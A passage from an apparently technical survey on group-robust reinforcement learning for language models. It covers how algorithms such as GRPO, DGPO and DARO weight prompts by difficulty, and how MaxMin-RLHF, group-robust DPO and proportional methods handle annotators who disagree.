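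The main results are averages, so they don't show whether the weakest group improved. Panaganti and colleagues report worst-group accuracy only in what they call a toy study of Prompt-GDRO on the MATH benchmark. The worst group's pass@1 was 33.92% with GRPO, 37.7% with class-based group DRO and 39.6% with their smoothed weighting. Class-based group DRO ended up putting most of the weight on about 12 groups, while the smoothed weighting kept about 24 groups active.

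The description of the study doesn't say how the groups were defined, so it is unclear whether this result is evidence that groups inferred from success rates can beat labelled ones. The groups can't be the ten bins, because the method kept 24 groups active. They are probably not finer bins of the same kind either, because the lowest bin would contain problems the policy almost never solves, and its accuracy would be close to zero rather than 34% to 40%. MATH labels every problem with one of seven subjects and one of five difficulty levels. The 35 possible pairs would fit the numbers, though Panaganti and colleagues don't confirm that they used them.

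If that is right, both versions of group DRO used the benchmark's own labels and differed only in how they calculated the weights. The study would show that smoothing spreads the weight more widely and perhaps helps the worst group, but not whether a trainer can do without labels. The 1.9-point advantage over the class-based version is also small compared with the sampling error. MATH has 5,000 test problems, or about 143 for each of 35 groups, and an accuracy near 38% on 143 problems has a standard error of about four points.

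## Treating each prompt as its own group: difficulty weights

The smallest possible group is a single prompt. With groups this small, the trainer needs no labels, clusters or bins, because it can estimate each prompt's success rate from its rollouts and base the prompt's weight on that estimate. Common algorithms do this implicitly, including some that weren't designed to weight prompts.

### The function each algorithm maximises

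Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several popular algorithms for rewards of 0 and 1 are gradient ascent on objectives of the same form:

$$J_h(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(p_x(\theta))\big], \qquad \nabla J_h = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h'(p_x)\,\nabla p_x\big]$$

Here $p_x$ is the policy's success rate on prompt $x$, and $h$ is an increasing function that depends on the algorithm. The slope $h'(p_x)$ is the prompt's weight, which determines how much a small rise in its success rate adds to the training objective.

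The plain policy gradient uses the raw reward, so $h(p) = p$ and every prompt has a weight of 1. *Rejection sampling* draws responses until it has a fixed number of correct ones, then fine-tunes the policy on those. Each of them is a given correct response $y$ with probability $\pi(y \mid x)/p$, so the expected update is $\nabla p / p$, the gradient of $\log p$, and the weight is $1/p$.

For GRPO, suppose the rollout set is very large. Its mean reward is then $p$ and its standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the expected update is

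$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[r\,\nabla \log \pi] - p\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi]}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

The first expectation in the numerator is $\nabla p$. The second is zero because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one. The weight is therefore $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is the slope of $h(p) = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$.

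The table gives the weights for large samples and for eight rollouts. Only the ratios within a column matter, since the learning rate can absorb any constant factor.

| Success rate | Plain policy gradient | Rejection sampling | GRPO, large sample | Rejection sampling, 8 rollouts | GRPO, 8 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 10.1 | 7.7 | 2.6 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 3.3 | 5.7 | 2.3 |
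| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 2.3 |

Suppose an update would raise one prompt's success rate from 10% to 15% and lower another's from 50% to 44%. The average falls, so the update is a loss under the plain policy gradient's objective, but it is a gain under the objectives of both rejection sampling and large-sample GRPO. If the first prompt instead rose from 85% to 90%, and the second fell as before, the update would be a loss under rejection sampling. Under GRPO it would still be a gain of exactly the same size as before, because GRPO's weight is symmetric around a success rate of one half and is therefore as large for nearly solved prompts as for hard ones.

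A simple way to remove this preference for easy prompts is to multiply GRPO's advantages by the share of wrong rollouts. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) analyses this change. The weight becomes $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is 3 at a success rate $p$ of 10% and 1/3 at 90%. *F-GRPO* (2026) uses a more general factor, $(1-\hat p)^\gamma$, where $\hat p$ is the observed success rate and a larger $\gamma$ shrinks the updates from easy prompts further.

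### What eight rollouts can detect

For a prompt with a 1% success rate, eight rollouts contain a correct response only about 8% of the time. When exactly one rollout succeeds, its advantage is $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.65, whether the true success rate is 12% or 0.1%, so the weight can't rise above 2.65.

The last two columns of the table follow from Davis and Recht's exact formulas for a finite number of rollouts. With eight rollouts, GRPO's weight varies only between about 1.9 and 2.6, so it's much closer to the plain policy gradient than under the large-sample formula. Rejection sampling from eight attempts still clearly favours hard prompts, but its weight can't exceed 8.

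Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate how many rollouts GRPO needs to produce 95% of its large-sample gradient. It needs 11 for a prompt that the policy solves half the time, 36 at a success rate of 10% and 69 at 5%. They also apply their formulas to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with success rates measured for Llama-3.1-8B. In the large-sample limit, dividing by the standard deviation raises the share of the gradient from prompts below 10% or above 90% from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with eight rollouts and the same starting difficulties, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

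### Large weights and small updates

The table may seem to contradict the earlier result that GRPO's advantages are largest in total for prompts with a 50% success rate. The explanation is that the weight multiplies $\nabla p$, which is itself small for very hard and very easy prompts:

$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,\big(\bar s_{\text{right}} - \bar s_{\text{wrong}}\big)$$

where $\bar s$ is the average gradient of the log-probability over correct or wrong responses. Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, call the product of the weight and $p(1-p)$ the effective weight. It is $p(1-p)$ for the plain policy gradient, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for GRPO and $1-p$ for rejection sampling. Relative to a prompt at 50%, a prompt at 1% has an effective weight of 4% with the plain policy gradient, 20% with GRPO and 198% with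 rejection sampling.

Some researchers complain that GRPO overweights extreme prompts, and others that it neglects hard ones. Both can be right because the first group compares GRPO with the plain policy gradient, and the second compares it with a rule that gives every prompt an equally large update.

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to $p$ itself. All of the functions define the same problem when there is a single prompt. With many prompts and a sufficiently flexible policy, they still share the same solution, answering every prompt correctly. The choice matters when prompts compete for limited training or model capacity, and Davis and Recht consider its effects hard to predict in that case.

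Heckel and colleagues give a justification for GRPO's weight. In their simplified model, a prompt's success rate $p$ rises at a speed proportional to $p(1-p)$ times the weight. If the total weight along the way is fixed, GRPO's weight gets a prompt from its starting rate to a target in the fewest updates. If we also count the work of finding rare successes, the best weight is $1/(p\sqrt{1-p})$, which favours hard prompts much more than GRPO's does. Both results concern a single prompt in isolation, so they don't settle how to weigh gains on one prompt against losses on another.

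### How success rates change under GRPO

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, follows a prompt's success rate through repeated rounds of an idealised GRPO. Each round finds the best possible policy for the current advantages and a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$, with no clipping. That policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by a factor proportional to $e^{A/\beta}$. The advantages of right and wrong responses differ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the odds of success after round $n$ are

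$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\,\exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1}) + \epsilon}}\right)$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's success rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The exponential is always greater than 1, so if the success rate settles down, it does so above $p_{\text{ref}}$.

With $\beta = 5$, a prompt that starts at 10% goes to 17.8%, then 15.8%, and settles near 16%. Prompts that start at 50% and 90% settle near 60% and 96%. All three improve, but the gap between the first two grows from 40 points to 44. In this model, GRPO with a uniform KL penalty can therefore improve performance on every prompt without helping the weak ones catch up.

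On very hard prompts, the success rate can oscillate from round to round. With the same $\beta$, a prompt that starts at 0.1% jumps to 35%, drops to 0.15%, then rises to 14%, and the swings continue. Each round starts again from the reference model, but the advantage of a success is huge when the previous round's success rate was low and much smaller when it was high. If $p_{\text{ref}}$ is exactly zero, the success rate stays at zero.

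Mroueh tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The average success rate on the test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. Mroueh also tracked the success rate on individual questions. It rose quickly to 100% on some, oscillated on others, and hardly moved on those that started at zero.

These patterns match the theory, but the size of the improvement doesn't. The experiment used $\beta = 0.1$, for which the exponential is at least about $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. Taken literally, the formula would bring a question from 1% to almost 100% in a single round. Mroueh attributes the remaining gap from the predicted values to computational and statistical errors. Real gradient steps are also far smaller than the theoretical jumps, and they change parameters that all prompts share. A prompt that starts at zero can therefore benefit from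 what the policy learns on other prompts, which the formula rules out.

### Balancing the updates and then favouring hard prompts

Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Harder Is Better*, want harder prompts to have larger updates than GRPO gives them, as long as the policy can sometimes solve them. Their method, Difficulty-Aware Group Policy Optimization (DGPO), has two steps. The first replaces the standard deviation in the advantage formula with the mean absolute deviation:

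$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\frac{1}{G}\sum_j |r_j - \mathrm{mean}(r)|}$$

The absolute advantages now add up to $G$ for every prompt with mixed results. With two correct rollouts out of eight, each correct one has an advantage of 2 and each wrong one −0.67, so the absolute values add up to 8. With four correct, the advantages are 1 and −1, and the total is again 8.

For rewards of 0 and 1, the mean absolute deviation is $2p(1-p)$, twice the variance. In the large-sample limit, the first step therefore gives a weight of $1/(2p(1-p))$, which is about 50 at a success rate of 1%, 5.6 at 10% and 90%, and 2 at 50%. This strengthens GRPO's emphasis on hard prompts, but also on nearly solved ones. Davis and Recht point out that dividing by the variance brings the objective close to the log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

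The second step corrects this by favouring prompts with a low mean reward. Among the $B$ prompts in a batch with mixed results, prompt $s$ gets an additional weight of

$$\lambda_s = B\,\frac{e^{-\hat p_s/T}}{\sum_j e^{-\hat p_j/T}}$$

where $\hat p_s$ is the fraction of its rollouts that are correct. Dai and colleagues use a temperature of $T = 2$, which makes the preference mild. With eight rollouts, a prompt with one correct answer gets 1.45 times the weight of a prompt with seven. Compared with a prompt that has four correct answers, its total advantage is 1.2 times as large, whereas in GRPO it is about two thirds as large. Prompts whose rollouts all fail still contribute nothing.

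The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems from MATH, with eight rollouts each, and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. Average accuracies in percent were:

| Method | Average |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.6 |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 37.4 |
| DAPO without dynamic sampling | 37.9 |
| GRPO with an earlier difficulty weighting | 38.3 |
| DGPO, first step only | 38.7 |
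| DGPO, both steps | 39.8 |

DGPO scored higher than GRPO on all six benchmarks. It gained 1.3 to 1.7 points on three other language models and 2.5 points on a model trained on geometry problems with diagrams. Dai and colleagues turned off dynamic sampling in DAPO to compare only the update rules. This is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of the weights, but it removes the component that mattered most in DAPO's own experiments. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much DGPO would add to training that already uses dynamic sampling.

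Stronger weighting didn't work better. With $T = 1$, the average was 39.0, and accuracy on AIME 2025, the benchmark with the lowest accuracy, was 9.1%. With the milder $T = 5$, AIME 2025 accuracy was 11.4%, compared with 10.2% for the default and 8.4% for GRPO. The differences are small on a 30-problem test, but they don't suggest that more weight on hard training prompts always helps on the hardest benchmark.

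Making the questions harder had a larger effect than reweighting them. Dai and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 rewrite each question in three ways without changing its answer, by adding a distracting story, inventing an abstract term, or replacing a number with a subproblem. Training with DGPO on the enlarged set brought the average to 42.2%, compared with 39.9% for the same amount of DGPO training on the original questions.

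### Learning a weight for each success rate

DGPO's weighting formula stays the same throughout training. In Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025), *DARO*, the weights are themselves trainable parameters. With eight rollouts, Difficulty-Aware Reweighting Policy Optimization (DARO) sorts prompts with mixed results into seven levels, from one correct answer to seven. It minimises

$$\sum_{\mu} \big(w_\mu L_\mu - \ln w_\mu\big)$$

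where $L_\mu$ is the GRPO loss for prompts with observed success rate $\mu$ and $w_\mu$ is that level's weight. The logarithm keeps the weights from shrinking to zero. Setting the derivative with respect to $w_\mu$ to zero gives

$$L_\mu - \frac{1}{w_\mu} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w_\mu = \frac{1}{L_\mu}$$

DARO would give levels with losses of 0.2 and 0.05 weights of 5 and 20, so each would contribute 1 to the weighted loss. Group DRO instead gives more weight to groups with higher losses. DARO's levels resemble the success-rate bins of Prompt-GDRO, but DARO is designed to keep any one level from dominating the loss.

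As in the earlier methods, the GRPO loss is a poor basis for setting weights. Before the first update on a batch, it mainly reflects differences in length, because DARO averages over tokens, which gives long responses more influence. Suppose half the responses at some difficulty level are correct and average 800 tokens, while the wrong ones average 1,200. The loss is then 0.2. If the lengths are swapped, the loss is −0.2, and the formula for the weight has no minimum, so the weight keeps growing. Zhou, Ma and colleagues' approximation of the loss also contains this difference in length.

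The weights may not get close to their targets anyway. Their learning rate is 0.001, and the run has 300 steps with two updates each, or 600 updates in total. The optimiser, AdamW, typically moves a parameter by no more than about its learning rate per update, so a weight can move by roughly 0.6 over the run, which is small compared with the difference between 5 and 20.

Zhou, Ma and colleagues trained three models on mathematics problems and compared DARO with four other methods. Average accuracies in percent over seven benchmarks, including three of those baselines, were:

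| Model | GRPO | GRPO without the division | DAPO | DARO | DAPO, step 300 | DARO, step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.7 | 17.8 | 20.3 | 21.4 | 20.3 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 39.6 | 39.6 | 40.1 | 40.6 | 39.1 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 48.6 | 48.4 | 50.8 | 47.3 | 49.0 |

DARO has the highest average on every model. DAPO is the most informative baseline because, like DARO, it generates rollouts for 384 prompts per step and discards prompts whose rollouts all receive the same reward, while GRPO generates rollouts for only 128 prompts. The averages appear to come from each run's best checkpoint. At the end of training, DARO led DAPO by 1.7 points on the larger Qwen model and 1.1 on the smaller one, but only 0.1 on Llama.

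DARO's results were inconsistent on AIME 2025, again the benchmark where the policy was weakest. For the smaller Qwen model, DARO had the lowest accuracy of the five methods in the headline results (5.7%) but the highest at step 300 (7.4%). Its consistent gain in average accuracy therefore doesn't show that it helps where the policy is weakest.

### Hard prompts and weak domains

A strict worst-group objective with one prompt per group would put all its weight on the prompt with the lowest success rate, which is probably impossible or has a wrong reference answer. Difficulty weights avoid this by averaging over all prompts, but they allow strong performance on some prompts to offset very weak performance on others.

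Even the logarithm, which penalises low success rates heavily, lets good results on most prompts offset very poor results in one domain. Suppose a policy solves 90% of the prompts every time, and the remaining tenth, which all concern law, only 1% of the time. Its average $\log p$ is $0.1 \times \ln 0.01 = -0.46$, the same as for a policy that solves every prompt 63% of the time. The worst-group objective would score the two policies 1% and 63%. CVaR over prompts would also expose the weakness in law, because it bounds the loss of every group above a chosen size. An average of transformed success rates gives no comparable guarantee, and smaller domains affect it less. DISCO addresses this by combining its difficulty weight with a weight for rare domains, but that requires domain labels.

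A domain of mixed difficulty can get less training than a domain where the policy does better. For example, a policy might solve every law prompt half the time. In an equally large medical domain, it might solve half the prompts 90% of the time and the others once in a thousand attempts, for an average of 45%. With eight rollouts per prompt, the absolute advantages for medicine add up to only about 23% of those for law under GRPO, and about 25% under DGPO. Most medical rollout sets contain only right answers or only wrong ones, so there is little for either method to reweight.

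A worst-group objective with domain labels would shift weight to medicine. But most of the extra training would go to the medical prompts that the policy already solves 90% of the time, because the others seldom produce a gradient. Raising the success rate on the easier prompts to 100% would bring medicine up to 50%, level with law, without any progress on the hard half of the medical prompts.

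## When the hidden groups are people who disagree

A good enough policy could do well at both algebra and law, even if they compete for training. But when people want opposite answers to the same prompt, no amount of training will produce a single answer that suits them all.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. 70% of users want A and 30% want B, and each gets a reward of 1 for the preferred answer and 0 for the other. If the policy gives A with probability $q$, the majority's expected reward is $q$, the minority's is $1-q$, and the average is $0.3 + 0.4q$. Three aims lead to three policies:

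| Aim | Probability of A | Majority's reward | Minority's reward | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Highest worst-group reward | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Answers in proportion | 70% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.58 |

The average-reward policy would be the same with a 51/49 split, and the worst-group policy would be the same with a 99/1 split.

Standard RLHF usually ends up close to the first row. A reward model fitted to the pooled comparisons scores A higher than B by $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. If the reference model gives both answers equally often, the best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient $\eta$ has odds of $(7/3)^{1/\eta}$ in favour of A. At $\eta = 1$ the policy is exactly proportional, giving A 70% of the time, but at $\eta = 0.1$ it gives A 99.98% of the time.

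The pooled comparisons don't even show that there are two groups. If every user chose A 70% of the time, the counts would look the same. To tell disagreement from indecision, you need either several comparisons from the same person or an assumption.

### Known groups: Group Robust Preference Optimization

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, start from comparisons that carry a group label. (They also abbreviate their method to GRPO, but it has nothing to do with Group Relative Policy Optimization.) It applies the worst-group objective to DPO:

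$$\min_\pi \max_g \; L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi, D_g)$$

where $D_g$ holds the comparisons from group $g$. At each step the algorithm draws a comparison from the pooled data, computes its loss $\ell$, and updates the weight $\alpha_g$ of its group:

$$\alpha_g \leftarrow \alpha_g \exp\left(\frac{\eta_\alpha\, \ell}{w_g}\right)$$

Here $w_g$ is the group's share of the data and $\eta_\alpha$ is a step size. The algorithm rescales the weights to add up to one, then takes a policy step multiplied by $\alpha_g / w_g$. A group with a tenth of the data comes up a tenth of the time, but dividing by $w_g$ makes each of its steps ten times larger, so its size gives it no advantage or disadvantage.

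The method avoids the conflict between A and B by adding the group label to the prompt, so the policy can learn A for one group and B for the other. Ramesh and colleagues prove that the ideal robust policy is then the same as the ideal ordinary one, because a policy that can treat each group separately gives each its best response however the groups are weighted. The weights matter only because real models have limited data, capacity and training time.

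The main test used Gemma-2B and survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. The preferred response was the most popular answer in a country and the rejected one was a random other answer, so the data contained no disagreement within countries. Over five runs, a robust version of IPO (a relative of DPO with a squared loss) had lower worst-group loss and higher worst-group accuracy than ordinary IPO. The fine-tuned model was already weakest on the same two groups before preference training, which Ramesh and colleagues attribute to the base model. They expect the robust version to help little when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn.

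### Clusters of annotators: MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, infer the groups. They need to know which annotator made each comparison and how many clusters to look for, but not who belongs together. Their procedure is a form of expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps:

1. Assign each annotator to the reward model that gives the highest probability to all of that annotator's choices.
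2. Refit each reward model to the comparisons from its annotators.

Suppose one reward model gives each of an annotator's choices a probability of 0.6 and another gives each 0.4. A single choice favours the first model by only 1.5 to 1, but ten choices favour it by 58 to 1, so the method needs annotator identities to group each person's choices together.

The algorithm then trains the policy with PPO. Before each update, it estimates the current policy's average reward under every reward model and trains on the one with the lowest average. The prompt doesn't include the user's cluster, so the policy has to balance the different clusters' preferences.

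Preference comparisons alone don't determine which cluster is worst off. Bradley–Terry probabilities depend only on gaps between rewards, so adding a constant to all of one cluster's rewards fits its comparisons equally well. In the 70/30 example, lowering all the minority's rewards by 0.5 would make the worst-group policy give B 75% of the time instead of half. The trainer therefore has to choose a convention for putting the reward models on a common scale, and the resulting policy depends on that choice.

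Chakraborty and colleagues motivate MaxMin-RLHF with what they call an impossibility theorem. A single reward model fits the average of the groups' preference probabilities, and the policy trained on it falls short of the policy tailored to a group by at least some minimum amount. This minimum grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share shrinks. But when groups' preferences really conflict, any single policy falls short for at least one group, including the policy that MaxMin-RLHF produces, so the method can only change who bears the loss.

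The first MaxMin-RLHF experiment trained GPT-2 on film reviews, with 80% of simulated users wanting positive sentiment and 20% wanting brevity. Each group was indifferent to what the other wanted, so their preferences didn't directly conflict and a short, positive review suited both. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long-winded text, while MaxMin-RLHF produced text that was positive and short.

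The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating 60 training annotators from two groups. The clustering assigned every annotator to the correct group after four rounds. A single reward model's accuracy on the minority fell from 70.4% with equal groups to 42.0% with a 10:1 split. On one pair of groups, the MaxMin policy beat the original model in 57.5% of comparisons by one group's standards and 60.0% by the other's. PPO with a single reward model won 56.0% and 52.0% with equal groups, and 55.1% and 45.1% at 10:1. These figures come from only 50 test prompts, so each has a standard error of about seven points.

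The 60 annotators appear to have been split evenly for the clustering, so it is unclear how well the clustering finds a small minority. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) raises this problem, repeats the film-review experiment with different minority proportions, and proposes learning features that the groups' reward models share.

### Answering in proportion without labels

In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose a method that needs neither group labels nor annotator identities. They define a group as everyone with the same favourite answer and try to give each answer a probability in line with the share of people who prefer it.

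The pooled comparisons put an upper limit on each share. Everyone whose favourite is answer $y_i$ prefers it in every comparison, so the group can't be larger than the answer's lowest win rate against any rival. The policy makes its probabilities proportional to these limits:

$$u_i = \min_{j \ne i} P(y_i \succ y_j), \qquad \pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

With two answers and a 70/30 split, the limits are 0.7 and 0.3, and the policy is exactly proportional. With three or more answers, the shares themselves may be impossible to recover. Kim and colleagues give an example with two populations:

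- In one population, a third of people rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, A, C, and the rest C, A, B.
- In the other, two thirds rank them A, B, C and one third C, B, A.

In both populations, A beats B and C, and B beats C, each by two to one. Yet B is the favourite of a third of the first population and of nobody in the second. As with the coloured digits, more pooled data won't show which population is the real one. The limits for A, B and C are 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, so the policy chooses A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. Every group in either population then gets at least three quarters of its proportional share.

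The guarantee can be much weaker, because with $M$ possible answers, no method that uses only pairwise win rates can guarantee every group more than $2/M$ of its share in all cases. For 20 answers, that is a tenth. To see why, suppose every pair of answers ties. The win rates then give no reason to favour any answer, but half the population may rank one particular answer first while the other half ranks it last.

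The analysis also assumes that everyone has a strict ranking and that the win rates reflect those rankings. If every user mildly prefers A and chooses it 70% of the time, the policy will still give B 30% of the time, although no user prefers B.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Standard RLHF's choice beat a random film in 78% of comparisons but gave some groups none of their share. The proportional policy won 60% of comparisons but gave even the worst-served group 49% of its share. The worst-served group gained less when they tested the method on a language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For users who differed in expertise, that group got 14.3% of its share, against 13.2% with DPO. For users who differed in preferred style, the figures were 50.1% and 37.9%. They used GPT-4.1 to judge which group each response suited, which added noise.

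### What groupwise distortion guarantees

Counting favourites ignores how strongly people prefer them. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much utility is lost by not knowing this. They define *distortion* as the highest average utility that any fixed mix of answers could achieve, divided by the average utility of the mix learned from comparisons. A distortion of 2 means that users get half the average utility that was possible.

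Comparisons can hide large differences in utility. Suppose a user chooses answer $a$ over $b$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(U_a - U_b))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and $\beta = 4$. Let 17% of users value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the remaining 83% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. Every pair of answers then ties in the pooled data, even though A's average utility is 0.17 and every other answer's is 0.083.

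*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the analysis to many groups at once, including overlapping ones such as parents and people over 50. Its algorithm keeps a separate mix of answers for each group and gives each user a weighted blend of the mixes for that user's groups. After each comparison, it updates the mixes and increases the weight of those that do better than the current blend.

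They prove that, as the number of comparisons grows, the distortion bound for every group approaches

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^\beta + 1}{e^\beta - 1}$$

The bound is 1.08 for $\beta = 1$, 2.07 for $\beta = 4$ and 5.0 for $\beta = 10$. It gets worse as choices become more consistent, because a user who always picks the better answer reveals nothing about how much better it is. No algorithm can improve on this factor in the worst case, when group membership is unrelated to preferences. But if a group's members share a favourite answer that the KL limit permits, the group's distortion approaches 1. The number of comparisons required grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

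Using each group's own best result as the benchmark avoids a weakness of worst-group training loss. A group that splits 60/40 on every question has a log loss of at least 0.67 even under a perfect model, while a group that splits 95/5 can reach 0.20. A rule that prioritises the group with the highest loss will keep favouring the more divided group after the policy has learned all it can about that group. Brodkey and colleagues similarly criticise Group Robust Preference Optimization because a group below the maximum loss may still be far from its own optimum.

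The guarantee requires someone to specify the groups in advance, and it requires each user's memberships to be observable both in training and in use. The proofs cover a fixed list of answers to one prompt, one comparison per user, and the same $\beta$ for everyone. If the data show who wants A and who wants B, the system can give each group its favourite, which removes the conflict. Without that information, the guarantee holds only for the population as a whole, so the result doesn't solve the problem of hidden groups.

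In a test with ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people in six overlapping groups, the average worst-group distortion was 1.08. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a single mix of answers for everybody that no other mix beats in pairwise comparisons, averaged 1.28. That was worse for the worst-off group than choosing coffees at random, which averaged 1.12.

### The case for each aim

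Maximising average utility counts everyone equally and takes into account how strongly they feel. If the 30% valued B at 3 and the 70% valued A at 1, the average would favour B by 0.9 to 0.7. Pooled comparisons are a poor guide to that average. *MixDPO* (2026) warns that common but weak preferences can outweigh rare but strong ones, and models preference strength as a distribution. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the time people take to choose as evidence of preference strength. It shows that response times can help identify the population's average preference without identifying individuals, provided a standard model of decision-making holds.

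The worst-group objective is most attractive when a small concession by the majority prevents a serious loss for the minority. Suppose a warning about a drug interaction raises the reward from 0 to 0.9 for the 3% of patients it matters to, and lowers it from 1 to 0.95 for the others, who find it slightly annoying. The average falls from 0.97 to 0.95, so a trainer who maximises the average will leave the warning out. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that the training objective itself causes such neglect and that later fixes don't remove the cause. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) adds that often only the people in a given situation can foresee how a decision will harm them, so their judgement may deserve more weight than their share of the population would give it.

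Proportional answers make the most sense when annotators have some authority over the system, as a kind of "mini-legislature". If a model talks to millions of people and always gives the majority's view on a contested question, none of them hear the other view from it. Proportionality also prevents a shift from 49% to 51% support from reversing every answer. It suits questions of taste or value better than questions of fact, where a false belief held by 30% of annotators would appear in 30% of answers. It can also miss a good compromise. If everyone valued a third answer, C, at 0.9, maximising either the average or the worst-group objective would mean giving C every time, but an exactly proportional policy would never give it because it is nobody's favourite.

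### Small groups with great influence

The main objection to the worst-group objective is that a group's influence doesn't depend on its size. With a 99/1 split, the 1% gets its preferred answer half the time, and the average reward falls from 0.99 to 0.50. A few coordinated annotators who prefer harmful responses could form their own cluster and have the same influence.

One reply is that other objectives are open to manipulation too. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences both under MaxMin-RLHF and under a method that maximises average welfare. In the worst case, a single dishonest annotator can make the average-welfare policy almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about something that matters to nobody. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social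 Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) finds that ordinary pooled RLHF is also open to exaggeration. A method can give nobody a reason to lie, but with $k$ annotators it can then guarantee at most $1/k$ of the best possible average welfare. This reply doesn't address the complaint about honest groups of 1%.

A better answer to that complaint is to limit the influence of small groups. Ramesh and colleagues suggest mixing the two objectives, with weight $\chi$ on the worst group and $1-\chi$ on the average. In the two-answer example, applying this mixture to the rewards with $\chi = 0.4$ still gives a 30% minority its answer half the time, but always gives the majority's answer when the split is 99/1. The switch is abrupt, since the minority goes from getting its answer half the time to never getting it when its share falls from 17% to 16%.

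Proportional alignment limits influence more gradually. Kim and colleagues prove that a group with share $w$ can't push the probability of its favourite answer above $(1+w)/2$ by misreporting. This worst-case limit is loose, since it allows a group with a 30% share to reach 65%. With only two answers, though, the same group can't push its favourite above 30%.

Kleine Buening and colleagues instead take the median of the annotators' estimated preferences on each feature of a response, which makes exaggeration much less effective. Under further assumptions, the incentive to lie shrinks as each annotator supplies more comparisons. But when 70% of annotators want more of a feature and 30% want less, the median falls on the majority's side, so the method overrides an honest minority as well as a malicious one.

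## Whether extra effort on hard prompts helps

Most group-robust methods shift training towards the prompts or groups with the lowest scores, on the assumption that more training will raise those scores. This works if the policy sometimes solves a prompt but has had too few updates from it. It wastes effort if the prompt is too hard for the policy, and it can do harm if the reward is wrong. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives an example of a wrong reward, for a question that asks how much Henry spent on pills over 14 days. The policy correctly works out 41 dollars a day and 574 dollars in total, but the reference answer is 41, so the response scores 0.

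A low success rate doesn't show whether a prompt is hard but solvable, impossible, or mislabelled. A policy that solves a prompt 5% of the time has a 66% chance of failing eight times in a row, and the rewards then look the same in all three cases.

### Training on problems of one difficulty

The same study tests the assumption by training on easier and harder problems separately. The researchers had the untrained model attempt each MATH training problem eight times. Easy@8 contains the problems it solved every time, hard@8 those it never solved, and medium@8 the rest. They also made subsets using fewer attempts, where medium@k requires at least one success in k attempts and hard@k requires that all k fail. As k rises from 2 to 8, medium@k grows to include harder problems, while hard@k shrinks to the problems the model fails most consistently.

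They then trained three models on these subsets, using GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt and the same rollout budget for each subset. Average accuracies in percent over five mathematics benchmarks were:

| Training problems | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9 | 36.1 | 21.3 |
| All | 37.6 | 46.7 | 20.8 |
| Easy@8 | 33.6 | 43.0 | 20.8 |
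| Medium@2 | 34.3 | 44.4 | 19.4 |
| Medium@4 | 34.9 | 44.7 | 19.7 |
| Medium@8 | 38.1 | 47.6 | 21.3 |
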